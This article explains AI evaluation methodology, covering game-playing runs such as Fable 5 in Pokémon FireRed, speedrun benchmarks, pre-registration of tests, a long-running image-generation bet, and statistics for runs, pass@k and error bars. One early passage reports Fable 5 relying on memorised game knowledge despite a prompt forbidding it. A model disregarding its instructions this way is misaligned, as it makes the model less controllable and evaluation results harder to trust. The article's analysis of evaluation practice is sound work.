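Hu, a Pokémon fan, tried to check Anthropic's claim with a harness of about 800 lines of code. At each turn, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. After every 20 turns, the model summarised what had happened and the harness discarded the old images. Hu used a Chinese fan translation of the game because that was the copy Hu had. The prompt included the instruction "Do NOT rely on your memorized knowledge of Pokemon games."

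In a single run on July 13, 2026, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It reached the 2,000-turn limit on the road to the next town. A few months earlier, Karten and colleagues had said that any progress in *Emerald* required a much more elaborate harness. Hu counts the run as one attempt without retries, though earlier runs with other models had helped shape the prompt. Hu published the code, the frames and the complete log, so anyone can check what the model received.

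It is unclear whether the game paused while the model was thinking. Hu writes that it never did, but also that the in-game clock advanced only about 19 minutes in a session of nearly seven hours. According to the prompt, the game advanced only when the model acted. The game most likely did wait, so the run is weak evidence of how well the model plays in real time.

The run also doesn't confirm that Fable 5 can finish the game. Hu extrapolated from the clock to a full playthrough of about 25 hours, and estimated that it would take tens of thousands of turns and cost in the low thousands of dollars. Extrapolating from the same figures gives about 158,000 turns and $5,800. If each of the eight badges cost as much as the first, the total would be about $520, before the final opponents. These two cost estimates differ by a factor of eleven, so they are little use for planning, and later parts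 of the game are harder.

Hu was ready to publish a simple success story before reading the model's reasoning. At turn 78, just after choosing its first creature, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that its rival would pick Charmander and start a battle. It also planned to collect an item called Oak's Parcel from a shop in the next town, though the game didn't mention the parcel until turn 219. Later, the model recognised a minor opponent from his opening line and tried to recall which creatures he used. Although the screen was in Chinese, the notes used the English names of towns and characters.

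Fable 5 clearly had prior knowledge of the plot, and forbidding it to use that knowledge had not worked. As Hu put it, "a clean input channel is not a clean knowledge state." A model may receive only screenshots during a run, but it also has what it learned in training. Hu accepted that every word of Anthropic's claim was true, but saw a problem in what readers imagine when they hear that an AI beat a game by vision alone.

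It's harder to tell how much the memorised plot contributed. For comparison, Hu ran the same model and harness on *Pokémon Crystal*, again in Chinese. In 763 turns, including restarts that sent it back to the beginning, Fable 5 never got past one early road, though it seemed to know the general plot. Hu concluded that the model's fluency depended on how much detail it remembered about a game. That is plausible, but *Crystal* has a different map and was made for an older console with a smaller screen, so familiarity wasn't the only difference.

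Memory can't be the whole explanation, either. The models in *Research Notes* could also recall the beginning of *Red*, including where to meet Professor Oak, and they still couldn't find the stairs. Something else had improved by 2026, and Anthropic's explanation, better vision, fits that well. The *FireRed* result is good evidence that Fable 5 can follow a familiar route with very little help from software, but much weaker evidence that it could find its way through a game not described in its training data. Hu planned to test that next, with an altered map that no guide describes.

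### When every model finishes

Once several models can complete a task, completing it no longer distinguishes them. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how quickly models finished parts of nine games. In *Pokémon*, three models reached the first badge. The times below assume about 60 frames per second, the Game Boy's normal speed.

| Player | Frames to the first badge | Game time |
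|---|---|---|
| Human record | about 40,435 | 11 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 160,021 | 45 minutes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 283,474 | 79 minutes |
| Grok 4.6 | 477,140 | 133 minutes |

A benchmark that recorded only completion would give all three models the same score, although Grok 4.6 took three times as long as Claude Opus 5. All three used the same harness at the highest reasoning effort available. But the figures appear to come from one run per model, and the gap between the fastest and slowest is slightly smaller than the gap between two runs of Sonnet in the PokéAgent tests. Several runs of each model would show whether Opus 5 is reliably faster.

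In another *SpeedrunBench* test, the agent edits and replays a recording of a complete run to make it faster, instead of playing live. On one level of the platform game *SuperTux*, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cut a recording from 9,498 frames to 9,428. When the harness let it try up to 200 versions per turn before submitting one, it reached 1,847 frames. The model and the starting recording were the same, so nearly all of the improvement came from letting it check more attempts.

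Fujinuma and colleagues also used this recording test to study memorisation, comparing *Pokémon* with *Tuxemon*, a similar but much less famous open-source game. Across ten models, the correlation between the rankings on the two games was −0.18, and they concluded that results on a popular game don't predict performance on an unfamiliar one. With only ten models, however, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.7 to 0.5, which includes a moderate positive correlation. No model improved the *Pokémon* recording by more than 1%, so that ranking may be mostly noise. Pairing the games is a good idea, but it would work better on a task where the models' scores differ more.

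### Checking one run

Six details are usually enough to tell which conclusions a run can support. Gemini's second run through *Blue* is a good example because Zhang documented it unusually well.

| Detail | Gemini's second run | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 | The first run used an older version, so the times don't isolate the harness |
| Harness | Fixed; game data, text map, pathfinder, boulder helper and critic | The claim should name the harness as well as the model |
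| Resets | Began on May 17, restarted on May 22 to coincide with a new Claude run | Probably harmless, because the reason was unrelated to Gemini's progress |
| Human help | None planned, unless a technical limit left Gemini permanently stuck | Supports calling the run autonomous |
| Attempts | One earlier complete run and one abandoned start | 406.5 hours is the better of two completed runs |
| Stopping rule | Play until Gemini finishes; if it is permanently stuck, improve the harness and restart | A finish was likely sooner or later, so the number of restarts matters |

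The stopping rule matters most. If the model got permanently stuck in 70% of runs with a given harness, a developer who restarted after each failure would have about a two-in-three chance of a finish within three starts. Improving the harness between starts would raise the chance further. Zhang announced the rule in advance and doesn't seem to have needed it, but a viewer who saw only the final run couldn't have known that.

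Anthropic's launch page gives no information about resets, human help, the stopping rule or the number of attempts for the *FireRed* run.

Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 finished *Pokémon Blue* once, in 406.5 hours, using Zhang's fixed harness. An older version of the model had taken 813 hours while Zhang was still building the harness.

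## Writing the test down before running it

Joel Zhang's stopping rule for Gemini's second Pokémon run was useful to viewers because he announced it before the run began. In pre-registration, the tester announces the plan for the whole test beforehand, then reports the results and any departures from the plan.

Writing the test down first matters because there are usually many reasonable ways to run it, and they can give opposite answers. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) used anchoring to demonstrate this. Anchoring is people's tendency to shift an estimate towards a number they have just seen. For example, people who are first asked whether a river is longer than 5,000 kilometres will usually guess a greater length than people who are first asked about 500.

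To see whether language models do this too, Vaccaro combined nine models, three system prompts (standing instructions to the model), three distances between the anchor and the truth, three ways of mentioning the anchor, five questions and two rules for outliers. That makes $9\times3\times3\times3\times5\times2 = 2{,}430$ set-ups. On the index Vaccaro used, zero means no anchoring, and people typically score between 0.3 and 0.6. The models' results ran from below zero, meaning estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1.

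A careful researcher would at least average over the five questions, which would remove some of that spread. But there are also 84 ways to choose three of the nine models. Vaccaro points out that someone could choose three from different companies that happened to agree, and report the agreement as a sign that the finding was robust. Vaccaro calls the exercise illustrative and takes no position on whether language models anchor.

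Psychologists have the same freedom, but they must spend weeks recruiting volunteers for each new version of an experiment. With a language model, running another version takes seconds and costs pennies.

### What the plan has to fix

*PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) sets out a six-phase procedure for AI evaluations: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis and conclusions. The tester registers the plan at the end of the third phase, before collecting the main data, and at the end of the sixth files a final report explaining every deviation from the plan. The registration can be public or visible only to chosen reviewers.

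The plan starts with the claim, which has to be narrow enough that some result could contradict it. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, their reporting standard for tests of whether AI models have dangerous chemical or biological capabilities. They ask companies to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" the capability, what would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions. The standard covers only the quality of the report, so a company could meet it with a poor test.

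The next item to specify is the exact model. Under Vaccaro's template, researchers give an identifier such as "gpt-4-0125-preview", since "GPT-4" covers several versions. They also give the dates of access, because a provider can change a model without changing its name. McCaslin and colleagues also want to know which safeguards were active, since a refusal can be mistaken for an inability to answer.

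Vaccaro asks for the exact wording of prompts, because small changes can alter the results. The plan should also describe the harness, including the tools, memory, number of retries and limit on output length. If another model grades the answers, the plan should include that model's version and prompt.

The tester next writes down the tasks, the number of runs, the scoring rule and the exclusions. Suppose a model answers 60 questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and refuses another 20. Its score is 60% if refusals count as wrong answers and 75% if the tester excludes them. Both rules are defensible, so the tester should choose one before knowing how often the model refuses.

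Without a stopping rule, a tester can stop when the results look good. If two equally good chess programs play up to 20 games with no draws, there is an 82% chance that the one the tester favours will be ahead at some point.

Researchers can still do trial runs. Vaccaro's template has a field for them, where a researcher who tried 15 prompts before settling on one would say so. Researchers can also register rules for adjusting the test along the way, such as switching to harder questions if the model gets more than 90% right in the pilot.

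### A three-year bet on image generation

People sometimes pre-specify a test without calling it that. In June 2022 Scott Alexander bet a reader called Vitor $100 that AI would soon correctly combine the parts of a complicated picture. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the terms. On June 1, 2025, they would give five prompts to the best image model available and generate ten images for each. One prompt asked for a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and another for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten images was right "in every particular." Gwern Branwen would settle any disagreement.

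One success in ten is a generous standard. A model that drew each scene correctly only 7% of the time would have had about an even chance of winning the bet. Shortly after agreeing to it, Vitor wrote in a comment under an essay by Marcus that counting only the best sample made the test too easy. But the terms stated the number of tries, so anyone reading the result could allow for it.

Three months into the bet, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, which shows the best of ten images from Google's Imagen for each prompt. Imagen refused to draw people, so Alexander had replaced them with robots, which the original terms didn't mention. He counted the cat, the llama and a robot farmer with a basketball, giving the last one some leeway because the robot wore a little hat. He credited another Google model, Parti, with only two prompts,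 since it got a third right on its 11th image.

The limit of ten images therefore worked, but the phrase "in every particular" left room to argue about what counted as a farmer. Vitor refused to concede. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, asked ten of its workers to judge the images. Nine accepted the best cat picture and five accepted the best llama, but nobody thought the robot looked like a farmer. Surge concluded that only the cat clearly met the terms, and Alexander agreed to wait.

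In January 2024 Surge's team gave OpenAI's DALL-E 3 two out of five. Late that year, *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3* gave Google's Imagen 3 four out of five, using only four images per prompt. Alexander scored Imagen 3's pictures from that December at three out of five, which would also have been enough to win the bet. He had asked Surge's chief executive for a verdict but got no answer, so he let the bet continue.

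On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o got all five images right on the first try, and Branwen agreed that Alexander had won. The colour of the basketball was still slightly debatable. The result was much stronger than the bet required, since a model that gets half its images right would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepted that Alexander had won the bet but disputed his post's implication that AI had "mastered" such pictures. The prompts had been public for three years, so they could have entered the training data. Marcus asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear, and it failed four times in a row. Marcus could pick prompts that made the model fail, so his examples don't provide a failure rate, but they do show that the model hadn't mastered such pictures.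 Alexander's post also shows GPT-4o failing on a harder prompt. A better bet would have kept the prompts secret until the day of the test, much as the First Proof team withheld its answers.

### Testing in secret before registering

In a drug trial, the date on a registered plan is strong evidence that the researchers wrote it before seeing the results, because they couldn't have treated patients who hadn't yet joined. The date is weaker evidence in a test of a released language model, because anyone can run the model many times before registering a plan.

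Registration still helps a little, even if the tester tried out prompts beforehand. If the chosen prompt did well by luck, it will probably do worse on a fresh run, just as a best-of-N result tends to fall on a rerun. But a prompt that exploits a quirk of the model will keep working, and the tester can present the best of a hundred prompts as the only one tried. At a temperature of zero, even a lucky answer tends to repeat.

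Researchers using Vaccaro's template are supposed to disclose their trial runs and attest that they haven't begun collecting data. A dishonest researcher can lie about both, though lying in a dated public document is riskier than leaving something out of a paper.

Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose a remedy that depends less on honesty. The researcher tries out the procedure on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models are eligible, and then runs it on the first eligible model released. Nobody outside the company that makes that model could have tuned the procedure to it.

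Thomas and colleagues tested this on two tasks with known answers. In one, a model judged whether each of 100 scientific peer reviews was written by AI. The reviews dated from 2020, before chatbots were widely available, so the correct share was 0%. In the other, a model compared 100 pairs of consecutive days in food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. They ran 20 models with 11 configurations of prompts and settings, some of which nudged the model towards a false finding. They counted a configuration as successful manipulation if the model called at least 3% of reviews AI-written, or picked the second day at least 53% of the time.

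On the reviews, 23 cases of manipulation could be tested on a later model, and 17 (74%) failed on the next one. On the diaries, 32 of 44 (73%) failed. Thomas and colleagues registered their own experiment on March 25, 2026, when 14 of the 20 models were already out. The first eligible model after that was Grok 4.20, released six days later. Seven configurations had manipulated the model before it, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20. With only seven cases, the 95% interval for that failure rate runs from about 49% to 97%.

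The diary figure is less impressive than it looks, because much of what the method blocked on this task was probably luck. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 100 pairs would reach 53% about 31% of the time, so even a repeat on the same model would eliminate about 69% of purely lucky results. Configurations that crossed the 53% line on one model crossed it again on the next 27% of the time, close to the rate for all valid diary results, about a quarter.

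The peer reviews include a clearer case. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 11% to 13% of the reviews AI-written when it received them in batches of ten, and none when it received them one at a time. A researcher could have reported a false finding from the batched results. The next models to give valid answers in those formats called none of the reviews AI-written.

Waiting for a newer model without registering would not give the same protection. Four of the six models released after the registration could still be manipulated by at least one configuration, and a researcher who hadn't registered could have looked for it. The method also didn't seem to hide real effects. When Thomas and colleagues built a true difference into the diary data, a repeat on the next model detected it about as often as a repeat on the same model. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

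Registering a test to run on the next model works for claims about a method, such as "this prompt makes language models better at chess." It can't test a claim about a model that is already out. For that, the tester can register first and choose the tasks afterward, for instance by public lottery.

### A one-page plan for a chess claim

Suppose a tester wants to check the claim that "model X plays chess at club level." Chess clubs have both near-beginners and experts, so the tester first has to choose a standard. The tester chooses Maia-1900, an engine that imitates stronger amateurs.

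| Item | Entry in the plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | X would score more than 50% against Maia-1900 under these conditions. In this test, that is what "club level" means. |
| Model version | Exact identifier, reasoning setting and dates of access |
| Prompt | Full text attached. The tester tried four versions in 30 trial games, also attached. |
| Harness | Each turn, X receives the moves so far and a drawing of the board. It gets no list of legal moves, chess engine, internet access or human help. Code attached. |
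| Tasks | 100 opening positions from a published list of 1,000. The first national lottery draw after registration supplies the random seed that selects them. |
| Number of runs | 200 games: X plays each opening once as White and once as Black. |
| Scoring | One point for a win, half for a draw. X gets one retry after an illegal or unreadable move, and a second failure on the same turn loses the game. |
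| Exclusions | None for X's own errors. If the service fails, the game resumes from the same position. |
| Stopping rule | Stop after 200 games, with no running total before then. If the provider withdraws X early, publish the games without a verdict. |
| Verdict | At least 114 points supports the claim and 86 or fewer counts against it. Anything in between leaves it open. |
| Also report | Number of illegal moves, and the score without forfeited games. These don't affect the verdict. |

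The lottery prevents the tester from rehearsing the exact games, but the tester could still tune the prompt against Maia-1900, so the plan also needs the record of trial games.

The verdict row would probably cause the most trouble after the test. If X scored 105 points, its developer might argue that it would have scored 120 without the forfeits. That may be true and worth reporting, but the verdict would still be open.

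A model exactly as strong as Maia-1900 would nearly always land in the middle band, and one with a true score of 57% would pass only about half the time. A tester who finds these demanding thresholds too strict can choose a weaker opponent or more games before registering the test. The next section explains how to choose the number of games.

Even a clear pass would support only the claim in the first row, not a claim about how X would do against people.

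### Evidence from medicine and psychology

Medicine has required registration for much longer than AI research has discussed it, and its trial results have changed markedly. In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%).

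None of the earlier trials had registered before publication, and all of the later ones had. Registration required researchers to name their main outcome, so they could no longer measure several outcomes and promote whichever came out best. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other heart-related outcome. If researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

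This doesn't prove that registration caused the fall, because the registered trials are also the more recent ones, and anything else that changed around 2000 could be responsible. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out a few other explanations. For example, the later trials didn't test drugs against stronger alternatives more often, since 64% of them used a placebo, compared with 60% of the earlier ones. But trial reports became more thorough in other ways, and there may have been fewer effective heart drugs left to find.

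The timing raises another doubt, because by Kaplan and Irvin's dates, 18 of the 25 later trials started before the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Those trials can't have registered before they began, though they may well have registered before anyone knew the results.

Psychologists turned to pre-registration after many published findings in their field failed to hold up. Vaccaro describes a large 2015 project that repeated published psychology studies. Almost all the original studies (97%) had reported statistically significant results, but only 36% of the repeats did, and the repeated effects were about half as large. The project showed how unreliable the published results were, but it didn't test whether pre-registration helps.

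More direct evidence comes from comparing registered with unregistered studies. Vaccaro cites several such comparisons, including one from 2021 by Scheel and colleagues, and reports that registered studies tend to find smaller effects and more null results. Scheel and colleagues looked at registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish before the results exist. This removes selection by both the researcher and the journal. A null result also harms the researcher less, so people may use registered reports for riskier ideas, which would produce more null results even if registration had no effect. Only a study that randomly assigned researchers to register or not could separate these explanations.

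These comparisons give good reason to expect that registration would make AI results less flattering. The size of the effect is hard to predict because testing a language model costs much less than testing a heart drug.

### Objections to registration

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, proposed the practice for natural language processing, the field that produced language models. Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux (2023), in *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research*, replied with a dialogue between Zeny, who favours registration, and the sceptical Socart.

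Socart worries about the extra work for reviewers, who are mostly researchers, and expects the forms to grow longer over time. Zeny answers that commenting on an early draft takes much less time than writing a full paper, and that early advice can spare researchers a failed experiment. Carro and colleagues say registration mostly shifts work earlier, because the tester has to choose an analysis at some point anyway. They concede that their procedure poorly suits tests on very short timelines, purely exploratory work, and routine tests with settled methods.

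Vaccaro argues that an experiment is worth registering even if it costs a dollar, takes 30 seconds, and anyone can run another, because the low cost and short time make it easy to try hundreds of versions and report one. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because other people can rerun the final version but can't see the ones the researcher discarded.

Exploratory work is a harder case. Socart cites a study which found that a multilingual language model could transfer what it had learned between languages, even those with different scripts, and did so best between languages with similar structures. The researchers could hardly have predicted all this. Zeny replies that such work needn't be registered, only labelled as exploratory. But Socart also suspects that if registered studies earn more respect, supervisors will steer students towards safe questions. Zeny would welcome that. Socart's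 worry seems more reasonable in a young field, where people are still discovering what the models can do, and it is a good reason to require registration only for firm claims.

Socart even defends a mild form of cheating. Two researchers, Ann and Bob, expect a certain technique to win. Ann finds that a different one does better and writes as if she had expected it all along. Bob keeps trying new datasets until his favourite comes out ahead. Ann's paper misleads readers about what she predicted, while Bob's misleads them about how good the technique is. Socart argues that tolerating Ann's rewriting reduces the temptation to do what Bob did. Zeny offers a better solution, which is to let Ann relabel her study as exploratory so that she doesn't have to pretend she predicted the result.

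A plan can also go out of date if the provider withdraws or replaces the model before the test is finished. The chess plan includes a rule for early withdrawal. A tester can reuse a plan for each new model, which makes the results easier to compare.

The most serious objection is that nobody may check the plan. Socart calls registration without enforcement "a bottleneck for the honest few." A researcher could register ten plans in private and reveal only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans, and that another, OSF, makes every plan public after a delay. These rules make it harder to hide plans, but somebody still has to compare the plan with the final report. People are much more likely to do this if the plan fits on one page and the report lists deviations from it, as Carro and colleagues require.

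### Current use and official guidance

Few AI evaluations seem to be pre-registered. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects public information about 635 benchmarks. The system's field for a pre-registration link had an entry for 0.0% of them.

That doesn't prove that nobody registered a plan. The system gathers most of its information automatically from existing databases, and the only other field at 0.0%, for whether a benchmark is still maintained, depends on developers volunteering the answer. The pre-registration field may be empty partly because no source supplies that information. But much more basic details are missing too. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and measure, 96.5% lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test, and 93.9% lacked the temperature.

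Some groups do pre-register their work. Carro and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, uses pre-registration to speed up its evaluations while maintaining quality. Reuel and colleagues registered the literature review behind their system.

The US standards agency NIST has drafted voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, and took comments on the first public draft until March 31, 2026, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In the draft, NIST advises evaluators to define their objectives and then choose benchmarks that fit them. These are also the first steps of a registered plan. Princeton researchers who commented on the draft urged NIST to make reliability an objective as well, because accuracy alone isn't enough.

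NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document published in July, doesn't cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also leaves out tests of AI agents on long tasks, such as playing through a Pokémon game, though many of its practices apply to them. It refers evaluators to other documents, including the NIST guidance, for the additional problems of agent tests, such as reliability and harness design.

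## Choosing the number of runs and the figure to report

The chess plan above calls for 200 games because averaging removes luck slowly. Suppose a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each run, and count a success as 1 and a failure as 0. A single run then has a variance of $p(1-p)$. If the runs are independent, their variances add, so the number of successes in $n$ runs has a variance of $np(1-p)$. Dividing that number by $n$ gives the success rate and divides the variance by $n^2$. The square root of what remains is the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one:

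$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If the true rate is 50%, the standard error is 16 percentage points after ten runs, 5 after a hundred and 1.6 after a thousand. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, halving the margin of error takes four times as many runs.

The formula gives too small an answer when runs tend to succeed or fail together. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) shows this with DROP, a reading test that asks several questions about each passage. A model that misunderstands a passage will probably get several of its questions wrong. Allowing for this raised the standard error of one model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points, which is about what a ninth as many independent questions would give.

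### Many runs or many tasks

A tester who can afford 1,000 runs could try 1,000 tasks once each or one task 1,000 times. Miller splits the variance of the average score into two parts. With $n$ tasks and $K$ runs of each,

$$SE^2 = \frac{V_{\text{tasks}} + V_{\text{runs}}/K}{n}$$

Here $V_{\text{tasks}}$ measures how much the true success rate differs from task to task, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures how much repeated runs of the same task differ on average. Running each task more times reduces only the second part, while adding tasks reduces both. In Miller's example, the tasks' success rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, so $V_{\text{tasks}}$ is 1/12 and $V_{\text{runs}}$ is 1/6.

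| How the tester divides 1,000 runs | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks, one run each | 1.6 points |
| 100 tasks, 10 runs each | 3.2 points |
| 10 tasks, 100 runs each | 9.2 points |
| One task, 1,000 runs | 29 points |

The tester in the last row knows the success rate on one task very precisely and almost nothing about the others.

This assumes that the tester wants to draw a conclusion about other tasks of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, published as NIST AI 800-3) calls accuracy on that wider set of tasks generalized accuracy, and distinguishes it from benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark. For benchmark accuracy, $V_{\text{tasks}}$ drops out of the formula, and the standard error in the second row falls from 3.2 points to 1.3. The evidence can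 therefore be strong enough to show that one model is better than another on the benchmark's questions, but too weak to show that it is better on similar ones. Customers mostly need generalized accuracy, because their own tasks aren't in the benchmark.

Adding tasks doesn't help with differences that come from the harness. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) rated the reliability of agent benchmark rankings from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a ranking that a new test would reproduce exactly. Rankings of complete systems, meaning a model together with its harness, scored between 0.94 and 0.99. Rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84, because the order often changed with the harness and few benchmarks included more than two or three harnesses. Even an unlimited supply of similar tasks would have raised a benchmark's score by only about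 0.1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one helped much more, raising the projected score for ranking models across varied work from 0.44 to 0.75.

### The number of runs needed to tell two systems apart

Suppose one system succeeds 60% of the time and another 50%. The tester first decides how much risk of error to accept. A common choice is the 5% level with 80% power. At the 5% level, a tester comparing two equally good systems will wrongly announce a difference 5% of the time. With 80% power, a tester will detect a real ten-point gap 80% of the time. The number of independent runs needed for each system is

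$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)\big]}{(p_A-p_B)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.25)}{0.10^2} \approx 385$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a gap half as large, between 55% and 50%, takes about 1,560 runs each.

A tester who makes only 50 runs of each has about a 17% chance of detecting the ten-point gap. The measured gap must be at least 20 points, twice the real one, to count as significant. If testers publish small tests only when they find a significant gap, the published gaps will be far too large.

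Comparing one system with a fixed standard takes about half as many runs, because only one side of the comparison is uncertain. In the chess plan, a model that truly scores 60% against Maia-1900 would reach the required 114 points out of 200 about 80% of the time. The tester would need about 780 games to give a model that truly scores 55% the same chance.

Giving both systems the same tasks can save many runs. Some tasks are hard for both systems and others are easy for both, and these differences in difficulty cancel when the tester subtracts one system's result from the other's on each task. If the correlation between the two sets of results is 0.5, the tester needs 193 tasks instead of 385. The systems' results would then differ on about a quarter of the tasks, and only those tasks help to decide which system is better. If the correlation is 0.2, the tester still needs 308 tasks.

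Miller's version of the sample-size formula covers both pairing and repeated runs. The article's worked example gives 969 questions for detecting a three-point gap, but it mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9 for the difference between the models. Its assumptions imply 1/12, which reduces the number to 727. The example also leaves out variation between runs. Including it under the same assumptions raises the number to about 3,600 with one sampled answer per question, or about 1,000 with ten. So repeated runs help a great deal when tasks are scarce and runs are cheap, although they can't replace tasks.

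### Five figures from the same ten runs

Suppose a system succeeds in three of ten runs of one task. Its mean success rate is 30%, but a tester could report at least four other figures.

One is pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. Another is pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all $k$ succeed. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual estimators. For a task with $c$ successes in $m$ runs,

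$$\text{pass@}k = 1-\frac{\binom{m-c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}, \qquad \text{pass}^{\wedge}k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{m}{k}}$$

where $\binom{m}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $m$. For a whole benchmark, the tester calculates the figure for each task and averages them.

There are 120 ways to choose three of the ten runs. Of these sets, 35 contain only failures and the other 85 contain at least one success, so pass@3 is 85/120, or 71%. Only one set contains all three successes, so pass^3 is 1/120, or 0.8%.

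A simpler method treats the 30% as exact, which gives 66% for pass@3 and 2.7% for pass^3. Over many batches of ten runs, however, its estimates average too low for pass@3 and too high for pass^3, while the counting method is right on average.

The best-of-10 result is "success" because at least one of the ten runs succeeded. For a majority vote, the system answers several times and submits its most common answer. Of the 120 possible sets of three runs, 22 contain at least two successes, so a vote of three would be right 18% of the time if all the wrong answers were the same.

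| Figure | Value for 3 successes in 10 runs | Use it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | The user makes one attempt at each job |
| pass@3 | 71% | The user can make three attempts and has a reliable way to spot a correct one |
| pass^3 | 0.8% | The system works unattended and has to succeed every time |
| Best-of-10 | Success | Searching for a record or a dangerous ability, with the number of runs stated |
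| Majority vote of three | 18%, if wrong answers agree | Nobody can check the answers, but it is easy to see which ones match |

A high pass@k is only useful to someone who can recognise the correct run, such as a programmer with a good set of tests or a mathematician who uses Lean. Someone asking for medical advice usually can't, and would do better to look at the mean or the majority vote.

Taking a vote across several runs can make a system more or less accurate. If a question has only one possible wrong answer, a system that is right 60% of the time will be right about 75% of the time with a majority vote of 11 independent runs, but one that is right 30% of the time will be right only 8% of the time. If wrong answers vary, voting can help the weaker system too, because three correct answers out of ten would win if the seven wrong ones were all different.

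All of these figures are very uncertain after ten runs. The robotics paper *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) lists the 95% interval for the success rate for every possible result of ten trials, and for three successes it is 11% to 60%. The true pass@3 could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 94%, and the true pass^3 from 0.1% to 22%.

The counting method also needs at least $k$ runs per task, so a tester with five runs can't use it for pass@10. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) instead fits a statistical model to the spread of success rates across tasks. With five runs per task, its estimates stayed close to those from 80 runs. That could save a lot of money if the model fits the benchmark.

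### Error bars for large and small tests

Miller's basic recommendations are that testers publish the standard error and the number of questions beside each score, account for questions that come in groups, and compare two models question by question where possible. Checking whether two intervals overlap isn't enough. If two systems score 60% and 50% over 300 runs each, their 95% intervals overlap slightly, but the difference is still significant.

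The simple standard error works well for benchmarks with thousands of questions, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) object to using it for small ones in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the method for large samples. In their simulations with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true value 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time, and intervals for smaller tests did worse. If a system gets every question right, the simple interval has no width, as if success were certain.

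They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which for a measured rate $\hat p$ and $z=1.96$ runs between

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For ten successes in ten runs, the Wilson method gives a 95% confidence interval of 72% to 100%. GPT-6 Astra proved two of 68 hard Erdős conjectures, and for that result the Wilson interval is 1% to 10%. The simpler normal approximation gives −1% to 7%, although a success rate can't be negative.

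Keller and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each question together with the ability of each model. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of their work, this gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than simpler methods did in a test on 22 language models and three benchmarks. The method needs more assumptions about the data but offers some ways to check them.

### How much agents vary between identical runs

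Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperature settings, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One model, Qwen3-32B, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% in the same harness. A developer who ran it once before and once after a trivial change could easily have reported a three-point improvement.

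They calculate that reliably detecting a two-point improvement on these 500 tasks takes about nine runs of each agent, and that detecting a one-point improvement takes 36.

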